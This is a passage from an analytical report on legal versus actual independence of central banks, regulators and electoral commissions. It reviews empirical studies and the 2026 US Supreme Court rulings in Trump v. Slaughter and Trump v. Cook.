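The negative relationship is weaker where a government has to satisfy an outside body. Ioannidou and colleagues found that in countries joining the European Union, stronger central bank laws went with more independent governors than they did elsewhere. They report a similar result for countries under an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, which lends to a government on conditions. A government that installs a loyalist could lose the membership or loan it is waiting for.

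Pressure from the IMF or the EU may not fully explain why a government appoints a respected economist as central bank governor. A government that needs an IMF loan also needs to calm investors, and might make the same choice for that reason alone. The outside pressure may also fade once the country has repaid the loan or joined the EU, while a governor chosen under it might serve for several more years.

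Ioannidou and colleagues found that populist governments were more likely to appoint politically connected central bank governors. In comparisons of governments within the same country, the relationship was statistically significant only for right-wing populists. A London School of Economics article reports that half of the governors chosen by right-wing governments came from right-wing parties, and that centrist governments chose the largest share of governors without party ties.

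### Inflation and debt crises

Governors with higher independence scores oversaw lower inflation. A rise of 0.37 in the score, or slightly more than one criterion, was associated with inflation about 24% lower, for example 7.6% instead of 10%. Ioannidou and colleagues convert this into 0.46 percentage points, but they start from average inflation of 1.82%, which looks too low for a sample that includes Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, so the proportional figure is safer to use. Once they allowed for other features of the country and the governor, legal independence no longer had a significant relationship with inflation.

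The governor's score made almost no difference in countries where the central bank had an explicit inflation target. The target may leave a loyal governor less room to do what the government wants, or these countries may differ in other ways.

The same rise in the governor's score was associated with a 4.1 percentage point fall in the probability of a sovereign debt crisis, in which a government cannot pay its debts on the agreed terms. Such crises occurred during only about 5.5% of governors' terms, so the estimate is large but based on about a dozen cases. Banking crises were not related to the score. Currency crises were related to it in the 2024 version but not in the 2025 version.

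Ioannidou and colleagues warn that political appointees may not have caused the inflation or the debt crises. A government that is short of money or already facing high inflation may be more likely to put an ally in charge of the central bank. Their inflation estimates also compare different countries, whereas their tests of legal reform follow each country over time. When they allowed for the inflation each governor inherited, the relationship remained but was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Research on changes of governor, covered under "Pressure on office-holders and their removal", also links political appointments to higher inflation.

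Researchers can use financial markets to study an appointment before the governor has done anything. Ioannidou and colleagues measured the return on two-year government bonds from five days before the news of an appointment to five days after it. A governor score 0.37 higher was associated with a return about 0.12% higher, which suggests that investors thought the government's debt had become slightly safer. This estimate comes from only 50 appointments, and the exchange rate did not react significantly. Slow changes in the economy are less likely to distort this test, but it measures investors' expectations rather than what the governor went on to do.

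### Protection for whoever holds the post

Other evidence makes legal independence look more effective. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators with stronger statutes changed heads less often (see "What makes legal guarantees hold"). Ennser-Jedenastik's study of tenure suggests who benefits. It followed about 300 heads of 100 regulators who served between 2000 and 2013, and compared the risk of losing office for heads with ties to governing parties, opposition parties or neither.

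At an agency with average legal independence, the risk of losing the post one year after appointment was 3.8 times as high for a head with opposition ties as for one without party ties. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and after five years there was no clear difference. Heads tied to the government were no safer than those without party ties, so governments seem to have removed opponents more than they protected allies.

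At agencies with strong legal independence, the extra risk for opposition-linked heads disappeared. One year into the job, it was statistically significant only at agencies scoring below 49 out of 100 for legal independence. Only 32 heads with opposition ties worked at such agencies at that point, and by the third year only 15 were at agencies where the extra risk still applied. In the first years, heads of more independent agencies faced a higher overall risk of losing their posts, possibly because they attracted more scrutiny. The benefit of legal independence appeared only after about six and a half years.

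These results can fit with partisan appointments because choosing a head and removing one are separate decisions. A secure term helps any head, including a party loyalist. Of the 105 heads in the study with known party ties, 73 took office while their own party was in government. When their party later lost power, they became heads with opposition ties. The law therefore partly protects one government's allies from the next government.

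Suppose a government appoints an ally to head an agency for a secure seven-year term and loses an election two years later. The agency is close to the government for the first two years, and its head can resist the new ministers for the next five. Someone who measures the head's uninterrupted tenure will conclude that the agency was independent throughout, overlooking the first two years, while someone who looks only at the appointment will call it political, overlooking the last five.

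Secure terms may protect allies less well at central banks. Ioannidou and colleagues found that governors with higher independence scores were less likely to leave early. A score 0.37 higher was associated with about a 32% lower risk. Political appointees therefore tended to leave sooner, possibly because a new government pushed them out or they fell out with their patrons.

How much a secure term helps also depends on whether power changes hands. If the ally's party loses an election, the new government has to work with a head it did not choose. If the party keeps winning, the head may never face a hostile government, and the law keeps an ally in office until the term ends, when the same party can choose a successor.

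## Pressure on office-holders and their removal

A government that dislikes the head of an independent body can pressure or remove that person, often without changing the law. Most of the systematic evidence comes from central banks, because analysts follow interest rates closely and report on the people who set them. In a different kind of case, the United States Supreme Court held in 2026 that most of the statutory protections for the country's regulators were unconstitutional, although the wording of the statutes had not changed.

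### How often governments press central banks

In January 2010, Martín Redrado resigned as governor of Argentina's central bank after President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner began using the bank's reserves to pay for government spending. His successor, Mercedes Marcó del Pont, was more compliant. In 2012, two years after the pressure began, the government rewrote the bank's charter, adding growth and financial stability to the bank's goals and making it easier for the government to borrow the bank's reserves.

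In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, Binder describes this case and measures how common such pressure is. She searched the regular country reports of two commercial research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International, for accounts of politicians pressuring or interfering with a central bank. For each case she recorded whether the politicians wanted looser or tighter policy, and whether the bank reportedly resisted or gave way. Her data cover 118 central banks quarterly from the start of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019.

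In an average quarter, 6% of the central banks faced reported political pressure, and about 39% faced it at least once. The share peaked at 14% in early 2019. Politicians nearly always wanted looser monetary policy. Pressure was most frequent in Angola, Turkey, Argentina, Myanmar, Venezuela, Syria and Japan. All but Syria and Japan were also among the places where central banks gave way most often, along with Vietnam and the six Central African states that share a central bank. The analysts who wrote the reports partly guessed whether a bank gave way, since a bank that cuts rates after a minister demands it may have been about to cut them anyway.

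Binder found almost no relationship between a central bank's legal independence and how often politicians pressured it. Turkey's central bank had an average legal independence score of 0.9 out of 1 from 2010, higher than about 90% of other central banks, but faced pressure in 60% of quarters. Political conditions predicted pressure better. Pressure was rarer in highly democratic countries and in those with strong checks and balances, and the strongest predictor of pressure was a nationalist leader or ruling party.

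This doesn't prove that the law is useless. A strong statute might help a governor to refuse, which a count of attempts would miss.

Inflation tended to rise after politicians pressured a central bank, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that the public sees the pressure, thinks the bank may eventually yield, and so expects higher inflation. But politicians complain most when a central bank is raising rates, which it usually does because it expects inflation to rise. Some of the later inflation might therefore have come without any pressure.

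### What happens when a government replaces the governor

Changes of governor are easier to observe than pressure. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examined 132 of them in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They read news reports from the time and classified each change by asking up to three questions:

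1. Did the change follow clear rules, with no report that the government was unhappy with the old governor or politically close to the new one? If so, it was routine.
2. If not, did the government remove the governor early, or did the news suggest friction or a political choice of successor? If neither, it was routine.
3. Did a personal scandal explain the departure? If so, it was routine. Otherwise it was political.

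All three researchers read the reports on the doubtful cases separately. They classified a case as a scandal only if they all agreed, so the method is slightly biased towards classifying a change as political.

Philipp Hildebrand's departure from the Swiss National Bank in 2012, after a controversy over his wife's purchase of 504,000 US dollars weeks before the bank capped the franc, counts as routine. Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 counts as political. For two decades, every governor had received a two-year extension after an initial three-year term, but Rajan left after public attacks on him, which required no dismissal or breach of law.

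By this method, 50 of the 132 changes were political, or 38%. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Eleven of the 28 economies had no political changes at all, while in four emerging markets at least three-quarters of the changes were political. The two kinds of change also tended to bring in different people:

| | Political changes | Routine changes |
|---|---|---|
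| Number | 50 | 82 |
| Average tenure of the departing governor | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| New governor came from inside the bank | 30% | 52% |
| New governor had a PhD | 34% | 60% |
| New governor belonged to a political party | 30% | 5% |
| New governor was "unorthodox" | 36% | 12% |

In this study, an unorthodox governor is one who favours unconventional tools, follows rules such as inflation targets more loosely, or is willing to coordinate with the government on its finances.

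The legal independence of a country's central bank was almost unrelated to the country's share of political changes. Legal scores also did not indicate where investors and forecasters trusted the central bank. In countries with no political changes, forecasts of inflation five years ahead stayed close to the official target. Forecasts were about one percentage point above target where most changes were political, and more than two points above it where political changes were the norm. Ioannidou and colleagues' index of governors' independence, described in the previous section, also predicted inflation, although legal scores did not.

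High inflation can also lead to governors losing their jobs, so these averages do not show which came first. Bolhuis and colleagues therefore followed each economy for two years after a new governor was announced and compared it with economies where no governor changed. For example, if short-term interest rates fell by 2 percentage points in the year after a political change and by 0.5 points elsewhere over the same months, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.5 points. They also allowed for recent inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates, in case the government had replaced the governor because the economy was already in trouble.

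After political changes of governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster. After routine changes, interest rates barely moved. These estimates have wide margins of error. Most of the effect on inflation came from political changes that installed an unorthodox governor. When the new governor was orthodox, the rise was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasts of inflation five years ahead rose only after the political appointment of an unorthodox governor, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point over two years.

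This makes the result harder to interpret. Governors who favour looser policy would be expected to loosen it, and voters might have elected a government that promised this. But appointing such a governor is also a way round the bank's legal independence. There were only 18 political changes of this kind in the full data, and fewer in the two-year comparison, which left out wars, fixed exchange rates and some IMF programmes.

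Forecasters seem to notice how a central bank governor came to office. When they expected inflation to be one percentage point higher, they expected the bank's interest rate to be about 0.73 points higher under a governor who had arrived through a routine change, but only about 0.49 points higher under a political appointee.

The type of departure also matters, though the simple turnover rate counts all departures alike. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu, which found that early removals and replacements with government allies raised inflation, while ordinary changes at the end of a term did not.

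### Populist governments and central bank law

Populist leaders present themselves as defending ordinary people against a selfish elite, and an unelected central bank that raises mortgage costs is an easy target. Among the 32 central banks for which Binder had data on leaders' speeches, political pressure was about twice as common under populist leaders as under others. One might therefore expect populists to dismiss more governors.

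Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a central bank governor before the end of the legal term. But when populism rose within a country, the central bank's legal independence tended to fall. The estimated fall was about 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index and 11.7 on Garriga's, so its size depends heavily on the index used. Countries that were more populist on average did not have weaker central bank laws.

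Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissing a governor is risky for a government because the dismissal is public and may alarm investors. If public criticism and threats already change the bank's decisions, the government has no need to dismiss the governor. It can also wait for the governor's term to end and choose a successor, which fits Ioannidou and colleagues' finding that populist governments were more likely to appoint governors with political connections. Monitoring only dismissals would miss both the pressure on sitting governors and the political choice of their successors.

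But a fall in a legal score does not always mean that politicians have taken control. In 2018, New Zealand's parliament amended its central bank law to add a second goal alongside price stability and transfer interest-rate decisions from the governor to a committee that includes a Treasury representative. New Zealand First, which Binder describes as having populist tendencies, strongly influenced the change. The second goal lowers the bank's legal score without giving politicians any say over its decisions, so the Treasury's seat on the committee is a better reason for concern.

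The data also end in 2018, before Turkey replaced its central bank governor several times in quick succession and before any US president had tried to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve.

### The American dismissals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. Under a 1914 statute, its five commissioners serve for seven years, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress gave similar "for-cause" protections to dozens of other agencies.

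On 18 February 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It required independent regulators to submit their important draft rules to the White House for review, and gave the White House budget office more control over their spending. It also barred their staff from taking official legal positions that contradicted the president or the attorney general. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks. A commissioner whom the president could not dismiss had some room to resist such an order.

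In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the authority to remove them. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. He also dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, including ones that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

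Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by a 1935 Supreme Court precedent. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the president might in this way end the agencies' bipartisanship and independence, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The precedent remained formally in force for most of the next year, but Slaughter was out of office and only members of the president's party sat on the commission.

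### How the Supreme Court ended the protection

The 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, arose from an almost identical dispute. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner appointed by Roosevelt's predecessor, without giving a reason that the statute allowed. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it had held that presidents may dismiss executive officers at will, but it decided that the FTC was different because its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

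Later justices narrowed the exception. In 2010 they rejected a second layer of protection from removal inside an agency, and in 2020 they rejected protection for the single head of an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the Court had also begun to question the precedent. The ABA Journal reported that Chief Justice John Roberts called it a "dried husk" at the hearing in December 2025.

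On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional, and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to a president. One person cannot enforce every law, so the president needs subordinates, and in Roberts's view they answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first government departments and, as he reads the record, accepted that the power of dismissal was the president's own. He considered the modern FTC to be exercising executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can run into billions of dollars.

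He also argued that independent agencies had never been independent of politics. He wrote that freeing an agency from the president often makes it more obedient to Congress, which controls its budget and powers. He supported this by quoting a 2001 article that Kagan, one of the dissenters, had written as a law professor. In his view, voters who dislike an agency's decisions should know whom to blame and be able to vote that person out.

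Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, answered that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and so leaves the matter to Congress and the president. She thought the debates of 1789 settled only whether the president could dismiss officials, not whether Congress could limit this power. More than a dozen presidents had since worked with agencies like the FTC. She accepted that accountability to the president was valuable, but argued that stability and impartiality were too, and that elected politicians were better placed than judges to weigh these values.

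Sotomayor thought the majority overstated the importance of dismissal. A president can choose the FTC's chair from among its members and influence its budget, and the agency's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. Both opinions therefore describe an agency that was less independent in practice than its statute suggested. They differ on whether Congress or the president had more influence over it, and whether its remaining independence was worth protecting.

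According to the dissent, legal guarantees depend on one another. Reserving seats for the minority party and setting seven-year terms achieve little if the president can dismiss commissioners at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. Melton and Ginsburg found a similar dependence among constitutional protections for judges.

The ruling left the agencies' powers intact. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that presidents would now control the vast rule-making and judicial powers that Congress had given to bodies it believed were independent. Congress had granted those powers by simple majorities, but it would find them hard to take back because a president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wanted the courts to limit the powers instead. Legislators who give an agency strong powers because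 its independence seems secure therefore risk the agency keeping those powers after it loses that independence.

Roberts left Congress free to create independent agencies that help with its own work, such as investigating and providing information, as long as they do not exercise executive power (a distinction that matters for an American AI regulator, as discussed in "What the evidence implies for AI oversight bodies"). He left open whether the new rule applies to specialist courts such as the Tax Court. Sotomayor complained that nobody could tell what the rule's limits were, and asked whether it would eventually cover ordinary civil servants.

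### Convention at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's statute was never especially protective, and it scored 0.48 on the Cukierman index for the 1980s, well below the statute of West Germany's central bank. Yet American presidents of both parties followed an unwritten norm against dismissing Federal Reserve governors, and none tried to do so in the institution's first 111 years. Turkey's central bank had a much stronger statute but lost governors in quick succession.

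The convention protected the governors' jobs better than their decisions. In the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Drechsel, who used that episode to identify political pressure in records of meetings between presidents and Federal Reserve officials. He found that such pressure raised prices strongly and persistently without increasing output. Bolhuis and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth picked up for a while after a political change of governor.

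Investors also react to attacks on the Federal Reserve. A 2023 study by Francesco Bianchi and three co-authors examined markets in a short window around tweets in which Trump criticised the Fed during his first term. After the tweets, interest-rate futures implied that investors expected lower rates, and the effect was larger for dates further ahead. Share prices rose and long-term government bond yields fell. Because the window was short, other news is unlikely to have caused these movements.

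Investors therefore seem to have thought that the Federal Reserve would give in slightly to pressure, even though neither its statute nor its leadership had changed. They don't seem to have feared much higher inflation, which would normally push up long-term yields. An attempt to remove a governor is a more serious threat than a tweet, so these results may be a poor guide to how markets would respond to a successful removal.

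### *Trump v. Cook*

The convention that presidents do not dismiss Federal Reserve governors ended in August 2025. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038, of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office. Trump called on her to resign and a few days later announced that he had dismissed her. The Federal Reserve Act allows a president to remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. Cook sued, and the courts kept her in office while the case continued.

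The administration argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause and that judges cannot review the decision, but it did not argue that the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional. Five U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed with the administration in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as *Slaughter*. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had both voted against Slaughter, joined the three dissenters from that case.

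Roberts held that the courts can review the president's reasons and that the threshold for cause is substantial. Whether misconduct meets it depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise, he reasoned, a president could use almost any past mistake as a pretext for removal, and governors would consider that risk when they voted on interest rates. By Hanretty and Koop's definition, that alone would make them less independent.

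However, the Court decided the case on a narrower ground. It held that a governor with a fixed term is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before dismissal, and that Trump had given Cook neither. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention notice or a hearing. The majority drew both requirements from a 1901 decision, assuming that Congress had that decision in mind when it wrote the Act in 1913.

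The two cases came out very differently:

| | FTC commissioner | Federal Reserve governor |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 7 years | 14 years |
| Grounds for removal in the statute | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | "For cause", with no definition |
| President's stated reason | Conflict with his priorities | Alleged mortgage fraud |
| Supreme Court vote | 6–3 for the president | 5–4 for the governor |
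| Protection after the ruling | None | Notice, a chance to respond and review by the courts |

The FTC's removal clause is more detailed than the Federal Reserve's but now protects nobody, while the vague words "for cause" protect the Federal Reserve's governors more than a plain reading would suggest. An independence index would give the FTC's clause the same score before and after the ruling. The strength of a statutory protection depends on how courts interpret it and, in the United States, on whether judges think the constitution allows it at all.

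The majority cited history to justify treating the Federal Reserve differently. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, answered to private shareholders, not the president, and Roberts considered the Federal Reserve their successor. Sotomayor agreed with the result, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she asked why the founders' distrust of political interference should protect only bodies that deal with money.

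The dissenters in *Cook* objected on other grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas thought that the alleged fraud was sufficient cause for removal. He would have applied *Slaughter* and struck down the removal protection if he had to decide whether it was constitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, whom Gorsuch joined, thought that the Court was deciding too much before the lower courts had examined the facts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought that the constitutional question needed more than a few paragraphs.

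The Federal Reserve is for now the only clear exception to the rule in *Slaughter*, and that exception rests on a one-vote majority. The Court did not decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook. When the Congressional Research Service described the case in July 2026, the lower courts still had to establish whether the accusation against her was true and whether it amounted to cause for dismissal. Congress could define cause more precisely or specify how a hearing should work, though a president could veto either change.

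A future president could also send a governor the charges and read the reply, as the Court described, and still dismiss the governor. The courts would then have to decide what counts as cause, a question the majority declined to answer in full. In Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, said it "remains to be seen" how Trump would fare in a second attempt.

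Allegations of personal misconduct also make political removals harder to count. Under Bolhuis and colleagues' third question, a governor's departure because of a scandal counts as routine. A government that wants to replace a governor therefore has an incentive to look for a scandal. If it finds one, researchers may have to judge whether the scandal was the reason for the removal or only the excuse.

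## Electoral commissions: legal status, autonomy and the quality of elections

A government has more to fear from an independent electoral commission than from an independent central bank, because an honest count can remove it from office. It also has considerable influence over the commission. *Getting away with foul play* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017) notes that politicians usually control the commission's budget and, in many countries, help choose its members.

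### Three legal models

The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises countries on elections, sorts countries into three legal models:

| Model | Who runs elections | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A commission legally separate from the executive, which manages its own budget | India, Thailand |
| Governmental | A ministry, such as the interior ministry, or local authorities | Denmark, Singapore |
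| Mixed | A ministry or local authorities run the vote, and a separate body supervises them | Japan, East Timor |

The independent model of electoral management is now the most common. Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2021), in *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*, count 113 countries that used it in 2006 and 130 in 2019. The net growth was among democracies, where the number rose from 70 to 90. Among non-democracies it rose from 43 to 49 by 2014, then fell to 40 by 2019. Some of these shifts may come from countries that changed regime and kept their commission. The number of constitutions that provide for an independent commission or electoral court also rose, from 11 in 1950 to 75 in 2013.

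Langford and colleagues find that V-Dem's average rating of electoral commissions' autonomy from government has not risen as much since 1950 as their legal independence, although commissions did gain staff and resources. The correlation between a country's legal model and its autonomy rating is only 0.08, so the model accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In their data, Bangladesh has a legally independent commission with no autonomy, while Japan's mixed system is almost fully autonomous. International IDEA's *Independence in Electoral Management* warns that setting up an independent commission is not enough to prevent political interference.

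### Why regional and global studies disagree

Studies of single regions offer some support for independent electoral commissions. In 2008, Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo found that Latin American elections since 1980 were more often free and fair where the commission was independent and professional and its members were not party appointees. A 2012 study of African commissions also reported a benefit. But *Election Commissions and Non-Democratic Outcomes* (Alderman and Alexander, 2021) describes a growing number of global studies that found no effect or a negative one. Sarah Birch's 2011 book linked legally independent commissions to worse elections, and in 2015 Pippa Norris found no effect.

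One of the largest global tests, by Birch and Van Ham, covers 1,047 national elections in 156 countries and territories between 1990 and 2012. For each election, they average V-Dem's ratings of vote buying, government intimidation, violence, and other irregularities such as ballot-stuffing, on a scale from 0 (widespread problems) to 4 (none). They compare countries that had the independent model with all the others. Legal independence had a slightly negative but statistically insignificant relationship with the quality of elections. In the raw averages, countries where the government ran elections did best.

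The raw averages mislead because of which countries use which model. Most established democracies still leave elections to ministries or mixed systems, and their elections were clean before anyone thought of creating a commission. Invented figures for 100 countries show how this can make commissions look harmful:

| | Run by a ministry | Run by an independent commission |
|---|---|---|
| 20 established democracies | 15 countries, average quality 3.6 | 5 countries, average quality 3.6 |
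| 80 other countries | 10 countries, average quality 2.0 | 70 countries, average quality 2.2 |
| All 100 countries | Average quality 2.96 | Average quality 2.29 |

Commissions do as well as ministries in the first group and better in the second, yet overall they appear much worse. A study of Latin America or Africa largely avoids this problem because it compares newer democracies with one another. When Birch and Van Ham left out the established democracies, the raw relationship turned positive but was not statistically significant. The mix of countries therefore explains the negative result better than it explains the lack of a clear benefit.

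Timing may also hide a benefit of commissions. Many countries created one because their elections had gone badly, so it started with the problems that led to it. Birch and Van Ham also had to use each country's legal model as of 2006 for the whole period, so a country that set up its commission in 2004 would count as having had one in 1994. They repeated the test on elections from 2007 to 2012 alone and got much the same result, so this error probably isn't decisive.

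Researchers disagree partly because they define independence differently. The Latin American result is partly about practice, since a commission earns a reputation for professionalism by its conduct. According to Alderman and Alexander, even the regional studies found that actual independence was more closely related to good elections than legal independence was.

### Whether more detailed rules predict independence better

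The three models are crude. Two commissions can both count as independent although the president appoints one and a cross-party committee appoints the other. Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett suspected that this caused much of the confusion. As van Ham and Garnett explain in *Building Better Electoral Management*, an early version of their work, they surveyed more than 50 commissions in 2016 and 2017 about their organisation. Their 2019 article divides legal independence into four dimensions:

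| Dimension | Arrangements expected to protect the commission |
|---|---|
| Institutional | A constitutional guarantee, and decisions that the legislature or courts cannot easily overturn |
| Personnel | Expert members without party ties, several bodies involved in choosing them, and long, secure terms |
| Financial | Control over its own budget, including day-to-day spending |
| Functional | A broad set of powers over the election |

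Van Ham and Garnett then tested whether each dimension of formal independence predicted how independent the commission was in practice. Even with this finer coding, the relationship was weak. Actual independence was associated with significantly better elections. *Who runs elections and how can they be improved* (James, Loeber and colleagues, 2019), a summary that van Ham and Garnett helped to write, concludes that legal redesign should be only one of several ways to strengthen a commission's actual independence.

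Fifty-odd countries is a small sample for testing so many rules, and van Ham and Garnett accept that a closer look at each country's politics might change their findings. The weak result still rules out the possibility that researchers had missed a strong effect only because they used three broad categories.

Some rules are also hard to score. Expert members look more independent than party nominees, but a commission on which rival parties watch each other may be harder to capture. Research on Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute suggests that party representation can work better than expert membership where politics is highly polarised. Svitlana Chernykh and Milan Svolik argue that a commission with a moderate bias towards the government may sometimes do more good than a neutral one. The government's supporters have little reason to distrust such a commission when it announces that the government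 has lost.

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (2021) proposes eleven criteria for judging a commission. It groups them in a similar way to van Ham and Garnett, but calls for checking both the rules and whether officials follow them.

### Legal independence under authoritarian rule

In 2015 van Ham and Lindberg found that legally independent commissions improved the quality of elections in non-democratic regimes, which suggests that legal design matters most where democracy is weakest. Melton and Ginsburg found a similar pattern for judges. In both cases, the likely reason is that established democracies already have other checks on the government, so legal independence adds less.

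Alderman and Alexander know of no other study that supports this result. Norris, by contrast, found no effect in these regimes and suggested that their commissions might be "convenient window-dressing". More than 80% of non-democratic regimes that hold regular elections have a legally independent commission, so having one doesn't stop a ruler from controlling the vote.

Thailand shows that legal independence can even help those who want control. Its commission, created in 1997, has nearly every protection on van Ham and Garnett's list. The constitution guarantees its independence, its members are non-partisan experts with single seven-year terms, and it manages its own money. These rules protected it from elected politicians. But Thailand's most powerful political actors include the army, the monarchy and senior officials, none of whom need to win elections.

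The weak point in the independence of Thailand's electoral commission was the committee that selects its members. Politicians allied with Thaksin Shinawatra, who became prime minister in 2001, were the first to exploit it. After the army overthrew him in 2006, the junta chose the next commission, and a constitution drafted under the military then gave judges hostile to Thaksin more power over selection. Commissioners chosen under those rules openly resisted organising the 2014 election called by his sister Yingluck, who was then prime minister. In 2019 the commission ran a much-criticised election after which the junta kept power, although its party had come second. Alderman and Alexander argue that government-run elections would have been harder for the old elite to influence, because Thaksin's allies were often in government.

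Thailand alone cannot show how common this is, and its ministries might have served the army just as well after a coup. The case also suggests that the usual measures of election quality are incomplete. The commission that the junta chose oversaw fairly clean elections in 2007 and 2011, both of which pro-Thaksin parties won. Between those elections, it brought cases that allowed the courts to dissolve Thaksin's parties. The commission would score well on a measure of ballot-stuffing and intimidation, which would not capture its role in those dissolutions.

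### When courts, media or civil society make up for a weak commission

Elections can be reasonably clean even if the electoral commission is not impartial. In Birch and Van Ham's data, the commission's autonomy was doubtful or worse in 40% of elections, but experts rated 35% of those elections free and fair. Where the commission was clearly partial, they rated 19% free and fair.

Birch and Van Ham argue that other institutions can make up for a weak electoral commission. A court can overturn the commission's decisions, journalists can expose fraud, and civic groups can watch polling stations and organise protests. If so, these institutions should make the most difference where the commission is weakest. To test this, they take scores for the independence of courts, the media and civil society from a separate human rights dataset and follow each country over time, allowing for the commission's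 resources, economic growth and the presence of observers.

The results fit the argument. Courts and civil society were associated with cleaner elections when the commission's autonomy was below about 2 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4. Courts and civil society made no detectable difference above that level, where most commissions were nearly or fully autonomous. The media made a difference up to about 3. Courts had little effect unless they were fully independent, and civic groups had little effect unless they were fully free, but even a partly free press helped.

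The scale could explain part of this pattern. An election with an impartial commission may already score close to 4, which leaves little room for a free press to raise the score. The finding for civil society is also fragile, since it disappeared when Birch and Van Ham used V-Dem's measures instead.

Case studies from three African countries show how courts, civic groups and the media can substitute for an independent electoral commission. In the Gambia, the president chose the commission's members, and it remained under the government's control. Shortly before four by-elections in September 2005, the commission decided to let people vote with a valid voter's card even if their names were missing from the main register. Opposition parties said this would invite fraud, and the High Court blocked the decision the day before the vote. In Guinea-Bissau, where the courts were weak, about 40 civic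 groups informally observed the 2005 election, though the law did not provide for domestic observers. Private radio stations played a similar role in Madagascar.

The Gambian case also shows how narrow the measure of election quality is. Yahya Jammeh seized power in a coup in 1994, and he and his party comfortably won the elections of 2001, 2002, 2006 and 2007 while his government harassed the independent press. The measure covers vote buying, intimidation, violence and fraud, so an election can score fairly well even if the opposition could barely campaign.

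Malawi is a clearer success. Its constitutional court annulled the 2019 presidential election because the commission had announced the result before dealing with complaints. The court ordered a new vote within 150 days, and the opposition won it.

Few countries with a captured commission can rely on such a court. Langford and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between judicial independence and the commission's autonomy, so courts usually lack independence where commissions lack autonomy. They suspect that independent courts help make commissions autonomous, though a government that respects one institution may simply respect the other as well.

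### Putting the commission in the constitution

Reformers often want the electoral commission to be established in the constitution, not just by statute. The legal scholar Michael Pal argues that the governing party can more easily capture a commission created by statute, because a parliamentary majority can change its members' terms or how they are appointed. A constitutional guarantee prevents an ordinary majority from changing those rules.

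Langford and colleagues used data on 153 countries from 1950 onwards to test whether constitutional provision for electoral commissions is associated with better elections. They measured election quality using a separate dataset that records whether there was widespread concern that an election would not be free and fair, and whether there was widespread violence around it. Constitutional provision had no significant relationship with concern, but the odds of widespread violence were about 75% higher in countries with such provision.

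The constitutional clause probably did not cause the violence. When Langford and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time, the relationship disappeared. Countries with violent elections probably had more reason to put a commission in their constitution, just as countries with weak courts have more reason to write strong guarantees for judges.

The test compares countries whose constitution provides for an independent commission or electoral court with all other countries, including both those with a statutory commission and those where a ministry runs elections. It therefore cannot test Pal's claim that constitutional commissions resist capture better than statutory ones.

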